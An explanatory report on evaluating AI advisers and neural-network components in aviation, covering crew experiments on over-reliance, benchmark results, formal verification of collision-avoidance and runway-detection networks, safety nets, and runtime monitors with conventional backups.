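A test of a diversion adviser might use 24 two-pilot crews. The pilots should be line pilots, who fly ordinary airline services, because test pilots know more about how prototypes go wrong. The crews first get the training an airline would give them on the adviser, then fly several routine flights in which it works well. Without this practice, they would be unusually suspicious of it. The routine flights also show whether the adviser interrupts crews unnecessarily.

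Each crew then makes three flights, each with a failure such as a loss of hydraulic pressure. On one flight there is no adviser, on another the advice is correct, and on the third it is wrong. The three situations need to be equally difficult but different, since a crew that has already seen an airport close will expect it next time. The testers vary the order of the flights and which situation goes with which kind of advice.

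When a test includes wrong advice from the AI, that advice has to be believable. For example, *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of medical emergencies, used a simulated AI to control the errors and gave each participant nine correct recommendations and three wrong ones. The errors were in borderline cases, where a real system might fail. In a cockpit, the AI might recommend a runway that is normally long enough but is too short for an aircraft with damaged brakes.

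An adviser that is right 75% of the time is useful for studying over-reliance, but it is too unreliable for any airline to buy. Pilots who have caught two errors in an afternoon will check later recommendations more closely. Giving each crew one wrong recommendation after a long run of good ones would be more realistic, but the experiment would then need more crews.

The main measures are:

- **Detection:** whether the crew notices the failure and the wrong advice.
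- **Response time:** how long the crew takes from the first sign of trouble to the right action.
- **Workload:** usually NASA's Task Load Index, in which pilots rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration.
- **Flight-path error:** how far the aircraft strays from its assigned altitude, speed or route while the crew is dealing with the advice.

The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

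| | No adviser | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crews that chose a suitable airport | 20 of 24 | 23 of 24 | 15 of 24 |
| Median time to decide | 7 minutes | 4 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Median mental workload, out of 10 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Median altitude error | 60 ft | 40 ft | 40 ft |

Nine crews chose badly after wrong advice, but four chose badly with no adviser, so the advice probably accounts for about five of the nine bad choices. Workload and altitude error were no worse with wrong advice than with correct advice. A crew that calmly accepts a bad recommendation has an easy flight until the landing, so a developer who measured only workload would miss the problem.

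If the real adviser is wrong 2% of the time, crews using it would choose a suitable airport on about 95% of flights, compared with 83% without it. That favours the adviser, but the increase from 20 crews choosing a suitable airport to 23 could be luck. If four crews did better with correct advice and one did worse, five coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven 38% of the time. The average also doesn't reflect how serious each mistake was. An unaided crew's poor choice might cause an hour's delay, while following the adviser's bad advice might send the aircraft off the end of a runway.

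Even if none of the 24 crews had followed the wrong advice, the true rate of following it could still be as high as 12%, at 95% confidence. The experimenters could also test the handover by switching the system off at a busy moment and timing how long the crew takes to regain full control.

### What recent experiments have found

*Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) summarises research on pilots' diversion decisions that compared complete recommendations with continuous hints about parts of the problem, such as marking an airport where the weather is getting worse. Pilots over-relied on the hints less often than on the recommendations, and took about as long to decide. Decisions were faster only when pilots received both, because the hints had already prepared them to judge the recommendation. A developer may therefore be able to reduce over-reliance by changing how the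 AI presents its advice, without making the underlying AI more accurate.

A larger experiment tested AIR-DA, an assistant from Collins Aerospace and Boeing. The German aerospace centre, DLR (2025), put 21 commercial pilots in a cockpit simulator between 29 September and 30 October 2025. AIR-DA helped them with controllers' instructions during taxi and take-off, with decisions in cruise, and with preparations for landing. Each pilot flew each of three scenarios twice, once with the assistant and once without. The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes and recorded their decisions, workload and awareness of the situation, then asked how much they trusted the system. DLR had not yet analysed the data when it described the study in November.

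This design gives a direct comparison for each pilot. But a pilot who flies the same situation twice may do better the second time just from knowing what will happen, so the order matters. DLR doesn't mention giving pilots deliberately wrong advice. Without it, the experiment would reveal over-reliance only if AIR-DA happened to make a mistake.

Other teams have tested assistants in flight. FlightGlobal reports that 24 students at the US Air Force Test Pilot School flew a Learjet 25 with and without an AI copilot, to measure its effect on workload, decisions and the diagnosis of ambiguous failures. Cascading failures were too dangerous to test in the air, so the researchers used a simulator at Stanford. These results were also still pending. The students were training to be test pilots, so they may be better than most line pilots at spotting a faulty system. DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based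 Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* describes crewed flights with simulated emergencies in the European project DARWIN, but "successfully" there means that the trials were completed, not that they measured a gain in safety.

Smaller studies can still be well designed. *AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025) compared three conditions with eight pilots in virtual reality: a checklist with almost no guidance, guidance from a language model that adapted to the pilot, and guidance in a randomly chosen form. The random condition separates the benefit of adapting from the benefit of having any guidance. The evidence is weaker for *FOCUS*, an assistant that helps a startled pilot to breathe steadily and notice missed information. Five pilots tried it in an A320 simulator and welcomed it, but their approval doesn't show that it improves pilots' decisions.

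### Why language models are harder to test

A runway detector receives an image of a fixed size and returns four corners, but a language-model adviser has to deal with whatever the pilot says. "Can we make Lisbon?" and "Is Lisbon still an option?" should lead to the same advice, but they may not. Repeating a question can also produce a different answer, because these models usually choose their words partly at random. Testers therefore can't list every question in advance or compare each answer with a single correct text.

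Testers can avoid some of this by judging actions. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) puts language-model agents in a simulated cockpit, gives them emergencies and checks their responses against the handbook for that aircraft. The agents sometimes left out steps when they repeated a task, and sometimes followed general aviation knowledge where the aircraft required something different. Repeated runs matter because small omission rates add up. If an agent has an independent 1% chance of leaving out each step of a 12-step procedure, it completes the procedure in 89% of runs, but has only a 30% chance of completing it ten times in a row.

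For spoken advice, testers could decide beforehand which facts an answer must contain and which errors make it fail. After a hydraulic failure, an answer might have to give the longer landing distance, and it would fail if it recommended a closed runway. Answers also need a length limit, because 100 words take about 40 seconds to say at a normal pace, and an aircraft at 250 knots covers 5 km in that time. Testers would still have to decide how many failures are acceptable.

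A good teammate also has to speak up. In one case from *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), based on the 1978 loss of a DC-8 near Portland, Oregon, the model plays the flight engineer of an airliner circling with a landing-gear problem. Fuel is running low and the captain wants another 15 minutes. Claude Fable 5.1 passed this case. In another case, set on a ship, Qwen 3.7 Max gave reasons to call the captain but never offered to do it, and the team decided to wait until the ship would be in hurricane-force winds. A model can therefore have the right reasons and still fail to change what the team does. Finding out whether a tired captain would listen to Claude requires tests with real crews. *LeRAAT* (2025), which connects a language model to the X-Plane flight simulator, made an early start on such tests with professional pilots.

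EASA's roadmap classes generative AI based on language models as hybrid AI, which Issue 02 of the concept paper does not cover. EASA included its research on language models in the programme of its September 2026 conference, but Ryan's report on the event gives no findings.

Attendees at the same conference voted on ten AI projects, including FOR-DEC AI, a proposed cockpit aid from the company Kairós Aeroespacial. FORDEC is a method that crews already use, with steps for facts, options, risks and benefits, decision and check. The software organises the information, compares options and points out uncertainty, and Kairós says the pilot remains the decision-maker. A vote can't establish how well the software works with a crew, but testers could use the FORDEC steps to check whether its facts were right, whether it missed a good option and whether it pointed out what was uncertain. They could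 then see whether crews noticed an omission.

### What the pilots object to

The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents European pilots, accepts AI that supports analysis or improves efficiency. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it says humans must remain "the sole decision-making authority". It opposes rules that might give AI even limited operational authority, and considers "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical use. It also warns that an AI may invent a solution at the limits of its design domain without alerting the pilot. It says manufacturers should use pilots' operational data only with the pilots' collective consent, and should not exploit it commercially or use it to punish them.

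EASA's proposal requires explanations, human oversight and monitoring in service, limits how critical the first AI systems can be, and forbids learning during operation. In CORDIS's *Increasing the trustworthiness of AI in aviation*, Stefano Riverso of Collins Aerospace, who coordinates the AIR-DA project, says, "Our digital assistants don't replace humans, but collaborate with them."

The ECA's demand for transparency is reasonable, but regulators who applied it strictly would exclude most neural networks, including the runway detector. Explanations aren't a complete answer either, since a persuasive one could make wrong advice harder to reject. A good experiment would include some wrong advice. DLR says the AIR-DA results will show how much such an assistant can help when one pilot flies a commercial aircraft for part or all of a flight, so the pilots' suspicion is understandable, even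 if Collins has no plan to replace them.

### Helping a crew and replacing a pilot

An experiment that gives two pilots an AI adviser can show whether the adviser helps them. To show that it can replace one of them, researchers would have to compare a single pilot using the adviser with a crew of two, and include cases where the single pilot makes a mistake or becomes ill.

As a first step, aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly the cruise while the other sleeps. According to EASA's final report on the idea, they argue that cockpits are already automated enough for this, given suitable procedures and training. *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) tested the idea with nine crews in an Airbus A350 simulator. The captain left the cockpit, and the other pilot faced either a sick passenger or two hydraulic failures. The returning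 captain was supposed to wait until 15 minutes after being called before helping, to allow for grogginess.

Most of the pilots coped well with the sick passenger. In the hydraulic scenario, three of the nine pilots flying alone rated their mental workload at 8 or more out of 10. One accidentally disconnected the autopilot seconds after the first failure, and noticed only because that set off another alert. Three crews left the thrust reversers, which still worked, out of their landing calculation and flew about an hour further to reach a longer runway. Rutten and colleagues couldn't tell whether the omission was deliberate. Many captains also broke the waiting rule, so managing alone would probably be harder than the scenarios suggest.

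The pilots asked for a system that would suggest diversion airports, taking account of weather and aircraft failures. The experiment did not test such a system, and it had no runs with two pilots on duty throughout, so it can't show how much safety the second pilot adds or how much of that an AI could restore. Rutten and colleagues present the experiment as a search for hazards and say nine crews are too few to estimate probabilities.

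EASA concluded from the wider study that, with current cockpits, nobody can sufficiently show that these operations are as safe as flying with two pilots. Its concerns include cross-checks, fatigue and detecting an incapacitated pilot. It now wants manufacturers to prove new "Smart Cockpit" technology with two pilots first. Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* quotes IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, as saying that safety "cannot be compromised for commercial convenience". The Air Line Pilots Association, which represents pilots in the United States and Canada, has campaigned with IFALPA and the ECA to keep at least two pilots in the cockpit.

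A replacement would have to detect when a pilot is incapacitated, for example. CORDIS reports that DARWIN validated a detector for "obvious" incapacitation. A pilot who has collapsed is easier to recognise than one who is confused by lack of oxygen but still answering the radio. False alarms are also a problem. If pilots became incapacitated once every 100,000 hours and the detector gave one false alarm every 1,000 hours, there would be 100 false alarms for every real case, and each might wake the other pilot or start an unnecessary diversion. An assistant that waits for the pilot's approval, as Merlin's did on its demonstration flight, would be no help if that pilot collapsed.

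Showing that two arrangements are equally safe also takes much more data than finding a large difference. If 19 of 20 two-pilot crews and 19 of 20 single pilots with an adviser handled an emergency correctly, the margin of error on the difference would still be roughly 14 percentage points, so the single pilots could be much worse.

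## What protects the aircraft in conditions no test covered?

The main protection is a separate monitor that can override the AI, together with a conventional backup that can take over. For small networks, engineers can also prove before flight that no input in a stated region, tested or not, leads to a forbidden output. But the proof doesn't cover inputs outside that region, and the monitor can fail in the same conditions as the AI.

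### Proving a property for every input

Formal verification proves that every input in a defined region produces an allowed output. The simplest method, interval bounds, puts a whole range of inputs through the network at once. Take the two-neuron collision alert from the first section, which alerts if y is above zero:

h₁ = max(0, x − 2)
h₂ = max(0, x − 6)
y = 1 − h₁ + 2h₂

Suppose engineers want to prove that it never alerts when the other aircraft is between 3 and 8 km away. Over that range, h₁ lies between 1 and 6 and h₂ between 0 and 2, so:

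lowest possible y = 1 − 6 + 2 × 0 = −5
highest possible y = 1 − 1 + 2 × 2 = 4

Because 4 is above zero, this proves nothing. But the network never actually gives a 4. The calculation combined the smallest h₁, which occurs at 3 km, with the largest h₂, which occurs at 8 km. Splitting the range reduces this error:

| Distance | h₁ | h₂ | Bounds on y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 km | 1 to 4 | 0 | −3 to 0 | Proved |
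| 6 to 8 km | 4 to 6 | 0 to 2 | −5 to 1 | Undecided, so split again |
| 6 to 7 km | 4 to 5 | 0 to 1 | −4 to −1 | Proved |
| 7 to 8 km | 5 to 6 | 1 to 2 | −3 to 0 | Proved |

The three remaining proved rows cover every distance from 3 to 8 km, which no number of tests could do. The engineers could not extend the proof to 10 km, because the network gives false alerts beyond 9 km.

Splitting soon requires a lot of computation, since cutting each of five inputs into 100 pieces gives ten billion boxes. Exact solvers instead split on whether each neuron is on or off. A network of 300 neurons could have 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations of states. A good solver rules out most of them without checking each one, but the computation can still grow exponentially with the size of the network.

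### The ACAS Xu proofs

The early ACAS Xu networks became the standard problem for this research because they were small and mattered to safety. Christensen and colleagues describe Reluplex as the first solver of its type designed for deep neural networks. Its developers used it to check ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. Later methods calculate the set of outputs that a region of inputs can produce, and researchers have used one to check that compression preserved the structure of the advisories in the original tables. In a comparison of several tools on collision avoidance, no tool could both settle every question and handle large problems.

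According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), solvers like Reluplex become impractical beyond a few thousand neurons. They also need full access to the weights, which a supplier may not want to share.

The ten properties concerned single advisories, but avoiding a collision takes a series of them. In 2022 Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran showed that an early ACAS Xu network could still lead to a collision, even when the sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed every advisory instantly and the intruder flew straight. The earlier proofs still hold, because none of them covered the whole encounter.

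### Proofs for cameras

A network that reads camera images has far more inputs, and a useful region of them is harder to describe. Many proofs let each pixel vary a little on its own, which represents noise fairly well but not movement. Turning the 512-pixel camera from the earlier example by one degree shifts the runway by about 8 pixels, so a pixel near the runway's edge may go from black to white. A region that let every pixel change that much would include almost any image, so no proof would succeed.

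Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) describe the camera's movement itself in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*. Because a runway is nearly flat, geometry determines which point in the original image ends up at each pixel after the camera moves. Their program calculates limits on each pixel's brightness over the whole range of movement and passes those limits to a verifier.

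To get the limits, it samples a few camera angles and uses the fastest rate at which the brightness can change. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.4 at 0 degrees and 0.5 at 1 degree, and can't change by more than 0.3 per degree. The highest value it could reach in between is:

(0.4 + 0.5)/2 + 0.3/2 = 0.6

If that limit is too loose, the program splits the range. Durand and colleagues report bounds up to 7% tighter than an earlier method's. They applied their method to a network that decides whether a runway is visible, and found that camera movement could make the network fail. The method assumes a flat scene, a known lens and nothing blocking the view, so it doesn't account for a raindrop or a parked aircraft.

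Developers sometimes simplify a network so that they can verify it. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* describes reducing a network's input images from 128 by 256 pixels to 8 by 16 to allow the use of a formal tool. Smaller images make proofs much easier, but they lose most of the detail that might distinguish a runway from its surroundings.

A proof covers only the property, input region and model that engineers gave the tool. The proof above doesn't show that the network alerts below 3 km. It also assumes exact arithmetic, but the aircraft's computer rounds its results. Engineers have to repeat the proof whenever they retrain the network. The most important property of a runway detector is that it finds the runway, and nobody can express that property in terms of pixels.

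### Safety nets

Collision avoidance has an advantage here, because the original table gives the right answer for every grid point. Christensen and colleagues use it to build what they call a safety net:

1. They train networks to reproduce the table's advisories.
2. They run the networks at every grid point and compare each answer with the table.
3. They store every point where the two disagree, with the correct advisory.
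4. In flight, the software rounds the situation to the nearest grid point and looks for it in the store. If it is there, the software uses the stored advisory. Otherwise it uses the network's.

The combined system therefore matches the table at every grid point, however inaccurate the network is, but a less accurate network needs a bigger store. The network is trained and tested on the same points, which would normally be a serious mistake, but here it never receives any other inputs.

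They built safety nets for HCAS and VCAS, the open-source imitations of ACAS X:

| | HCAS (turns) | VCAS (climbs and descents) |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Average agreement before correction | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of the store | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |
| Total | 4.8 MiB | 222.8 MiB |

On a desktop processor, an advisory took less than a tenth of a millisecond, and ACAS X needs only about one a second.

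Christensen and colleagues say the totals are about three and one orders of magnitude smaller than the table, but their comparison is with a much larger ACAS X table, which needs 4 GiB. A plain list with one byte for the advisory at each grid point would take only about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, and would give exactly the same answers without a neural network. More compact storage could reduce the VCAS safety net to an estimated 20 MiB, which is smaller than that list. A more important test would be a full-size system such as ACAS Xu, which has over a billion states in each part. Nobody has shown that a network would stay accurate enough there to keep the safety net small.

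The guarantee also has gaps between the grid points. HCAS has 41 values for the intruder's bearing. If they are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, and rounding to the nearest one can change the bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. For an intruder 20,000 feet away, that is a sideways error of almost 1,600 feet. The original tables interpolate between neighbouring points instead of rounding.

An earlier safety-net study avoided this problem by dividing the inputs into 304,000 boxes and trying to prove agreement over each whole box. It used a fast method based on bounds first, then exact solvers for the boxes still undecided. For any box without a proof, it stored the table's answers. But the study fixed both aircraft's speeds and the time to loss of vertical separation, and its networks took up at least 122 MB.

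A safety net also reproduces any mistakes in the table, and it is no use for a camera, which has no such table.

### Monitors in flight

Where no proof is possible, engineers can watch the system while it flies. EASA wants developers to monitor whether the inputs are inside the operational design domain (ODD), whether the outputs meet the expected performance, and whether the system's confidence is high enough.

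#### Is the aircraft inside its ODD?

For simple parameters this takes only a few comparisons. Software can calculate the sun's height from the time and the aircraft's position and compare it with the 3-degree limit. Visibility is harder to check because the airport's report may be half an hour old.

For ODDs that engineers derive from data, Christensen, Köster and colleagues set the limit by choosing what share of good conditions the ODD may wrongly exclude. Suppose that share is 1%, and engineers have 999 recorded conditions that they didn't use to build the ODD. They calculate a membership score for each and use the tenth lowest as the limit. A new condition from the same source then has about a 1% chance of scoring below it. This controls false alarms, but it doesn't show how many dangerous conditions score above the limit.

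#### Is the input unlike the training data?

Another check has to look at the image or the network's answer to catch something like de-icing fluid on the lens. The network's own confidence is unreliable. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, trained a runway detector to estimate its own error, but warn that it may be highly confident and badly wrong on unfamiliar images. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* mentions running several networks and looking for disagreement. That works only if they don't all make the same mistake.

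Valentin and colleagues add a geometric check adapted from satellite navigation. The four runway corners give two measurements each, eight in total, and the aircraft's position and orientation have only six unknowns, so two measurements are left over for checking. The software finds the position that best fits the network's corner locations, calculates where the runway's corners should appear from there, and compares the two sets of locations. If one corner is 10 pixels out of place and the network's stated accuracy is 1 pixel, probably no position fits and the software rejects the result.

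The check takes little computation and doesn't require knowing why the network failed. But it only detects an error when the marked corners don't fit the runway's expected shape. If the network marks the corners of a parallel runway of the same size, they pass the check and the aircraft lines up with the wrong runway.

#### Is the command safe?

A command monitor checks what the aircraft is about to do, without using the image. It might reject a bank of more than 30 degrees or a descent that would reach the ground short of the runway. The safety trips on the X-62A work this way. Ancel et al. (2022) designed a monitor that runs independently of the autopilot on uncrewed aircraft. It predicts when the aircraft will break a limit, chooses from a set of responses, changes the autopilot's mode if necessary and informs the remote pilot. Ancel et al. (2024) describe flight tests in which either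 the software or the pilot could carry out the response.

ASTM International's *ASTM F3269-21* (2021), an industry standard for this arrangement, gives methods for limiting the behavior of functions that developers have not assured in the usual way. Its examples include a ground-collision avoidance system and a machine-learning autopilot.

### Handing over in time

An alarm is useful only if there is still time to recover. Suppose a faulty detector makes the aircraft drift sideways at 3 metres per second, and the aircraft must stay within 20 m of the intended path. The monitor needs half a second to confirm the fault, the backup needs another half second to take control, and the drift takes two more seconds to stop:

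distance = 3 × (0.5 + 0.5) + 3 = 6 m

The last 3 m is based on the assumption that the drift slows steadily. The monitor must therefore act before the aircraft is 14 m off the path. If a pilot has to take over and needs five seconds, the aircraft drifts 19.5 m after the monitor acts, so the monitor would have to act at half a metre off the path. It would then interrupt nearly every approach, which is another reason the first response near the ground has to be automatic.

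The backup also has to be able to take over from whatever state the AI left the aircraft in. A conventional autopilot may land well from a stable approach but not from a steep bank at 100 feet, so testers should begin its trials from the worst state the monitor allows. The backup has to be running already, with its own position estimate, because starting it could take longer than the recovery.

In some situations, there is no safe backup to take over control. The runway alignment study concerns an aircraft that has already touched down and needs steering along the runway. Three cameras feed three networks, each with a filter that blocks unfamiliar images. If glare makes all three filters block their images, the aircraft gets no steering information, which the study rates as catastrophic, the same as wrong information. Unless the aircraft has another way to steer, a filter that blocks an image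 to prevent wrong information leaves it with no information.

### Testing a monitor

Testers need many cases in which the AI fails and many in which it works. The failures can come from simulator searches, flight trials, or faults that engineers plant, such as a frozen image or a shifted corner.

If a monitor catches all of 300 independent failures, the calculation used for failure-free hours supports a detection rate of at least 99% for similar failures.

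Even a low rate of false alarms per image can interrupt many approaches. Suppose the monitor checks ten images a second on a one-minute approach and wrongly rejects one image in 10,000. If the errors are independent, it will interrupt about 6% of approaches. If the detector it monitors fails once in 1,000 approaches, there will be almost 60 false alarms for every real failure. Each unnecessary go-around carries some risk.

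The monitor could wait for three bad images in a row before raising an alarm, which would remove most isolated false alarms but delay real ones by 0.2 seconds. Testers should measure the time from the start of the failure to the alarm and report the slowest cases as well as the average. They should then let the backup take over in a closed-loop simulation to see whether the aircraft recovers.

An alarm that comes too late for the backup to act should count as a missed one. If a monitor detects 297 of 300 failures, its detection rate is 99%, but if 15 of those alarms come too late, it protects the aircraft in only 94% of cases.

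### What a 99% monitor is worth

Suppose a runway detector gives dangerous guidance on one approach in 1,000. If a monitor catches 99% of these failures and the backup always works, the aircraft would follow dangerous guidance on only one approach in 100,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of the failures happen in low sun over a wet runway, and that the monitor uses the same camera. In those conditions it catches only half of them:

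| Conditions | Detector failures per million approaches | Share the monitor catches | Missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun, wet runway | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| All others | 900 | 99% | 9 |
| Total | 1,000 | 94.1% | 59 |

The monitor now makes the system 17 times safer instead of 100 times. Improving it in ordinary conditions would barely help, because even a perfect score there would leave 50 missed failures. A monitor that used satellite position, which glare doesn't affect, might catch 99% of failures in both rows and miss only 10.

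The backup can share the weakness too. If it also relies on the camera and fails in half of the low-sun cases it receives, it adds 25 failures, bringing the total to 84 per million.

EASA asks developers who duplicate a function to check that the errors of the two items are uncorrelated. The practical way to do this is to run both on the same difficult inputs and count how often they fail together. Using several cameras doesn't guarantee independence. The network chosen in the runway alignment study had a combined squared error four to six times as high at night as in other conditions, so if all three channels used it, they would all become less accurate at night.

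### Does this only move the problem?

EASA accepts a monitor with a traditional backup as a way to make up for gaps in the evidence about the network, but the safety assessment has to include the monitor and the backup, and they may need to be independent of the AI. This partly supports the objection that the developer still has to prove reliability, only for the monitor and the backup instead of the AI.

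*Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes* (Peterson, DeVore and colleagues, 2020) proposes run-time protection as an alternative to current ways of assuring software. The usual argument for it is that a monitor and a backup can be much simpler than the network. For example, a bank-angle limit takes a few lines of ordinary code. Engineers can trace it to a requirement, test it with full MC/DC coverage and prove that no command above the limit gets through. The backup may be an autopilot with decades of service. Developers may not have to change the monitor or the backup when they retrain the network.

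That reply is convincing for command limits but much weaker for perception, because deciding whether the strip of asphalt ahead is the right runway is about as hard for the monitor as for the detector. If the monitor is another neural network, it needs its own training data, ODD and tests. Christensen, Köster and colleagues left learned detectors out of their method for this reason. The FAA's research report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* also calls for more work on real-time monitoring.

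The backup poses a similar difficulty. If it can land safely in every condition, the aircraft doesn't need the AI for safety, though the AI might still save fuel or reduce the crew's workload. If the backup can only abandon the landing, the aircraft needs a second airport that it can reach and land at without the AI, and enough fuel to get there.

Simple limits are most useful in conditions that nobody foresaw, because they don't depend on the cause of the error. A limit on bank angle works whether the network's error came from glare, fluid on the lens or something else, as long as the attitude sensors are right. But a bank limit won't catch an aircraft that turns gently towards a taxiway. To detect that, the monitor has to locate the runway without using the camera, and at a small airfield with no landing beam, satellite position may be the only source available.
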